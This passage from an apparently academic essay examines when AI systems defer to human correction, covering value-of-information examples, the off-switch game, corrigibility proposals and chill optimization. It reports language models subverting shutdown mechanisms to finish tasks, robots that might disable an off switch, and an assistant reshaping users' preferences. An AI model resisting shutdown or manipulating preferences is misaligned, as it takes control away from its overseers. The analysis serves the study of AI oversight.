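where E stands for the expected value. The first term assumes that the designers choose after learning the answer, and the second that they choose before. The difference is never negative, and it doesn't depend on any aversion to risk. If the designers will learn nothing, the two terms are equal and waiting has no value.

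| Credence that y is essential | Run now | Never run | Wait for the answer | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +6.7 | 0 | +8.9 | 2.2 |
| 10% | −14 | 0 | +8.1 | 8.1 |
| 50% | −107 | 0 | +4.5 | 4.5 |

In the first row, waiting is better than running the system now, even though a one-off calculation favours running it. If waiting reduces the payoff by one unit, it is still the best choice at any credence between about 0.4% and 89%. The credence needed to justify holding back therefore falls from 4% to 0.4%, because holding back no longer means giving up the gain for good. In *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, Traeger (2014) distinguishes the value of learning from the net value of preserving something while one learns. In this example, at a credence of 1%, the first is 2.2 and the second is 1.2.

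Waiting also avoids some of the difficulty of comparing losses across hypotheses on a common scale. If delay causes no loss, waiting gives the better of the two results under each hypothesis, so no rescaling can make it worse than running the system now or never running it. The scale matters only when designers must decide how much loss from delay to accept.

Waiting for an imperfect answer can still help if the answer is accurate enough. If a study gives the right answer 90% of the time under either hypothesis, waiting is worth 5.1 at a prior credence of 10%, compared with 8.1 for a perfect answer. If the study is right less than about 73% of the time, waiting is worth nothing, because even a reassuring result would not justify running the system. A larger possible loss requires a more accurate study. After a reassuring result from the 90% study, designers still have a credence of 1.2% that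 y is essential, which is enough to justify stopping the system if the loss exceeds about 730. If the loss is unlimited, no imperfect study could justify running the system.

### Exceptions to the case for waiting

Henry found that people who expect more information before their next choice should take a less irreversible position now, a result known as the irreversibility effect. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) reports that participants behaved largely as the theory predicts. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods, though it holds more widely than economists had generally recognised.

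It is also unclear how much the effect matters in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the effect justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what forests are worth. But in a survey of 158 people about improving water quality in an Iowa lake, the value of being able to learn for another year was more than 75% of what people would pay for the improvement.

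A more serious exception for omitted values arises when only an irreversible commitment can reveal whether a project is worthwhile. Charlier considers such cases in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, with the release of genetically modified organisms as the example. The case for waiting can then disappear. If designers could find out whether y is essential only by destroying it, they would learn nothing about this from another ten years of caution, and the one-off calculation would apply again.

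### Changing the objective along the way

Designers can also let the system run and correct it as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if people can replace the proxy objective at regular intervals, they no longer have to switch an efficient robot off immediately, because it never wastes the resources it takes from omitted attributes.

People then have to choose which attributes to include, based on each attribute's sensitivity, which is the utility gained from a small increase divided by the resources that increase uses. In the recommender example, the scores start at 2 for revenue, 3 for engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being. Each extra point adds one unit of utility, but points use more resources as the score rises, so the sensitivities are about 0.25, 0.17, 0.08 and 0.08. At the start, revenue and engagement are the right attributes to include.

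By Theorem 3, any small efficient change that raises the proxy also raises true utility if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities and scores them by true utility, with the other attributes held at their present levels in the formula. Such a change moves resources only from attributes where they do less good to attributes where they do more. The result can fail for larger changes, because they also change the sensitivities.

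In the recommender, spare capacity lets revenue and engagement rise to about 3.7 each before diversity or well-being has to fall, which raises the total from 17 to 19.5. If the system then shifts attention evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, the total peaks at 20, when all four scores are 5, more than half of the way through the optimization. Optimizing the proxy fully ends in a loss, but the total drops below its starting value of 17 only when revenue and engagement pass about 6.9.

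In Proposition 4, people pick the most sensitive attributes again at each interval, and utility keeps rising as long as the robot can't leave the safe neighbourhood before the next check. The guarantee ends when the attributes that go into the proxy are no longer strictly more sensitive than the next most sensitive one. Proposition 5 shows that if the proxy always contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot keeps all the others constant, the process converges to the best possible state. All three results assume the compactness condition, diminishing or constant returns in utility, and constant or rising resource use.

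In the running example, the sensitivity of y relative to x is (x/y)^(1/σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution, so the scarcer good is the more sensitive one for any finite elasticity. Designers who always direct new resources to the scarcer good reach ten units of each without knowing whether y is essential, how steeply utility falls or how to put the hypotheses on a common scale. None of the earlier rules had this advantage. Designers still need to know that the two goods have equal weight, which everyday trade-offs can show.

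People also need to check often enough. Suppose the system instead moves half a unit from y to x between checks, and people intervene only if they are worse off than at the start. When y is down to half a unit, M is still about 3.1, more than three times its starting value. By the next check, y is at its floor and M has fallen to 0.0045.

Neth objects that the method requires the same measurements that people lacked when they resorted to a proxy. Any attribute might have to be added to the objective at some point, so people must be able to measure all of them, and they must also measure true utility to find the sensitivities. The robot must also keep some attributes constant that nobody may be able to observe. This objection rules out using the method for a value that nobody has identified. It is weaker when people can say which of two things has become scarcer but can't write a formula for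 how much each is worth, because choosing the attributes requires only a ranking.

### Stopping when things get worse

Neth proposes a less ambitious approach called "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can, let the system optimise it, and stop when they notice things getting worse. Then they look for a better proxy and start again. They only need to tell whether true utility is going up or down, not measure every attribute. But they lose the guarantee of reaching the best state, or even of improving on the present one, because the first proxy might do harm from the start.

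The rule can work even if people are slow to notice a loss. Suppose y is essential, M is √(xy), and the system first grows both goods to ten units and then shifts resources to x. The first half-unit shifted reduces M by only about 0.1%, which nobody would notice. If people stop the system once M is 20% below its peak, they have 16 units of x and 4 of y, and M is still eight times its starting value.

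Delay is much more dangerous. At half a unit per check, the system needs only eight more checks to bring y from 4 to its floor. If the effects of losing y take that long to reach people, people will order the system to stop only after y has hit its floor. Neth also points out that people need to know why things are getting worse. A natural disaster may make a helpful system look harmful, and good luck elsewhere may hide the damage from a harmful one.

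### The off-switch game

A person can stop a system only if the system allows it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot whose goal is to maximise a person's utility would let that person switch it off. The robot is uncertain how good an action would be for the person. It can take the action at once, switch itself off for a utility of zero, or propose the action and let the person decide.

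If the person approves exactly those actions that are good for them, proposing an action is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. If the person stops it, the robot can infer that the action would have been harmful, so stopping serves its own goal.

The waiting example also applies here, with the person's decision as the answer. A robot that is 10% confident y is essential expects −14 from maximising x without asking and +8.1 from asking first. A robot that is certain y is substitutable gains nothing by asking, and if it thinks the person might wrongly refuse, it prefers to act at once.

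People make mistakes when they answer. The table gives the error rate above which asking is no longer the robot's best option, assuming people are wrong equally often whether the action is good or bad.

| Credence that y is essential | Act without asking | Ask someone who never errs | Highest error rate at which asking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −14 | +8.1 | 27% |
| 1% | +6.7 | +8.9 | 20% |
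| 0.1% | +8.8 | +9.0 | 2.4% |

Above these rates, the robot in the first row switches itself off, while the robots in the other two rows act without asking. The limits also depend on the loss. If utility when y is essential is ln M instead of 1 − 1/M, the limit at a credence of 10% falls from 27% to about 6%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for a robot whose beliefs about the action's utility follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The advantage of asking is

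vr − |m|c,

where r is the average rate at which the chance of approval rises with the action's utility, and c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty favours asking, and confidence combined with an erratic person favours not asking. Sometimes that is right. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want can't propose anything worthwhile. Another limitation is that the robot can learn only from the person's decision. If it could learn about y in some other way, it might disable the switch, investigate and then decide for itself.

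### Why a system might not ask

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two reasons why uncertainty about human preferences may not be enough. The first is that some agents don't value information. The theorem that free information never hurts applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update their beliefs correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable, so a realistic agent should have some doubt about its future reasoning, and that doubt can make it rational to refuse information.

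Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes, or that have a range of credences instead of a single one, may also refuse information. This is a problem for the cautious designs considered earlier. A system that judges each option by its worst case over a range of credences may protect y better when it acts alone, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it will ask.

The second reason is that people's signals can mislead. In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob is considering a hotel for Alice, whose utility from it is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 40. Asking first raises this to 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly, but if the answer that reaches Rob is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, he does better by booking without asking. The answer might be wrong because Rob mishears Alice, because she deceives herself,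 or because she has strategic reasons to mislead him.

Rob would still be willing to listen to Alice if it could then ignore her, but deferring means giving up that option. Whether Rob defers therefore depends on its prior beliefs. Neth argues that designers will find good priors as hard to specify as good objectives, which the off-switch game was meant to save them from having to specify.

Differences in information can affect whether an AI system defers to a person, even when both are rational. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the person and the system each see only part of the situation. The system can always defer to a rational person who sees everything, but it has no incentive to defer if it sees everything the person sees. Between these two cases, giving the person more information can make the system defer less. Showing people better data about y is still a good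 idea, but it may not give them more control.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a system will stay under the supervision of boundedly rational people only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about their utility, rather than relying on a single best guess. It also shows that people can look irrational when they aren't, because someone who has to choose between two options they find incomparable may pick one today and the other tomorrow. Questions about losing y entirely could easily produce such reversals. A system that treats these reversals as mistakes would have less reason to ask people in the cases where they most need to be asked.

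### Deference that does not depend on the odds

Designers could instead make obedience a separate goal that always comes first. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, across a broad class of decision problems, no agent maximising a single reward can meet all five standard requirements for accepting correction and shutdown. It proposes several rewards in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after satisfying the safety rewards. Benavoli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about shutdown instructions.

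Strict priority is a deliberate form of fanaticism, since the smallest improvement in the chance of obeying a shutdown order outweighs any gain in the task. That may be acceptable if obeying usually sacrifices little task performance, but strict priority protects y only after somebody gives the order.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is more optimistic about agents without such a rule. It argues that an agent that cares about human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent to defying a shutdown request, because the request is a credible signal of what the person wants. This assumes that the agent does care and understands the request. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow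 shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over a user's requests.

A third approach makes the system avoid unfamiliar plans. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe an idealised agent whose rewards actually lie between 0 and 1, but which starts out believing that they could be as low as −L. Once it is used to high rewards, it expects that a new plan could improve them only slightly but might make them much worse. For example, suppose it expects 0.9, and a new plan might bring a permanent reward of either 1 or −99. It would reject the plan if the chance of −99 were above 0.1%. When its expected value drops to −1 or lower, it hands control to a trusted mentor.

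Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor while consulting mentors less and less often. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's earlier agent, it has a guaranteed speed of learning. They also prove that the agent's own optimisation never causes an event with a sufficiently simple description unless a mentor has caused it first. But a larger L weakens the performance guarantee, and the exact agent cannot be computed. The agent also cannot be more careful with y than its mentors are.

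### Learning too late

The two-period example assumed a perfect answer but included no way of getting it. Small changes cannot provide one, because the rival utility functions give nearly the same values close to the status quo. But moving half a unit from y to x leaves M at 1 if the goods are perfect substitutes, 0.93 if the elasticity is 2 and 0.87 if it is 1, and people might be able to tell these outcomes apart. Temporarily trying such a shift in one place, with y still intact elsewhere, could therefore be worth much more than further study of ordinary choices.

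Even that trial would show only how replaceable y is when half of it remains. If y becomes hard to replace only near some critical level, a trial that stops above that level will look reassuring. More generally, Ebtekar and Cohen note that an agent must try every finite sequence of actions, including those it cannot recover from, to be sure of eventually finding the best policy in an arbitrary environment.

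People may also fail to recognise the loss. Suppose they never reject a harmless plan, but notice the danger to y in only half of the cases where it is essential. A robot with a credence of 1% that y is essential still prefers asking to acting alone, so the off-switch incentive works as intended. Yet people approve half of the plans that would destroy y when it is essential. If they never notice the danger, they approve all of these plans, and asking does not protect y.

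Some losses could leave people unable to notice them. Neth mentions that an assistant might change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Users of a feed that gradually eliminated diversity might stop wanting any, and their approval of the feed would then be poor evidence that diversity had never mattered.
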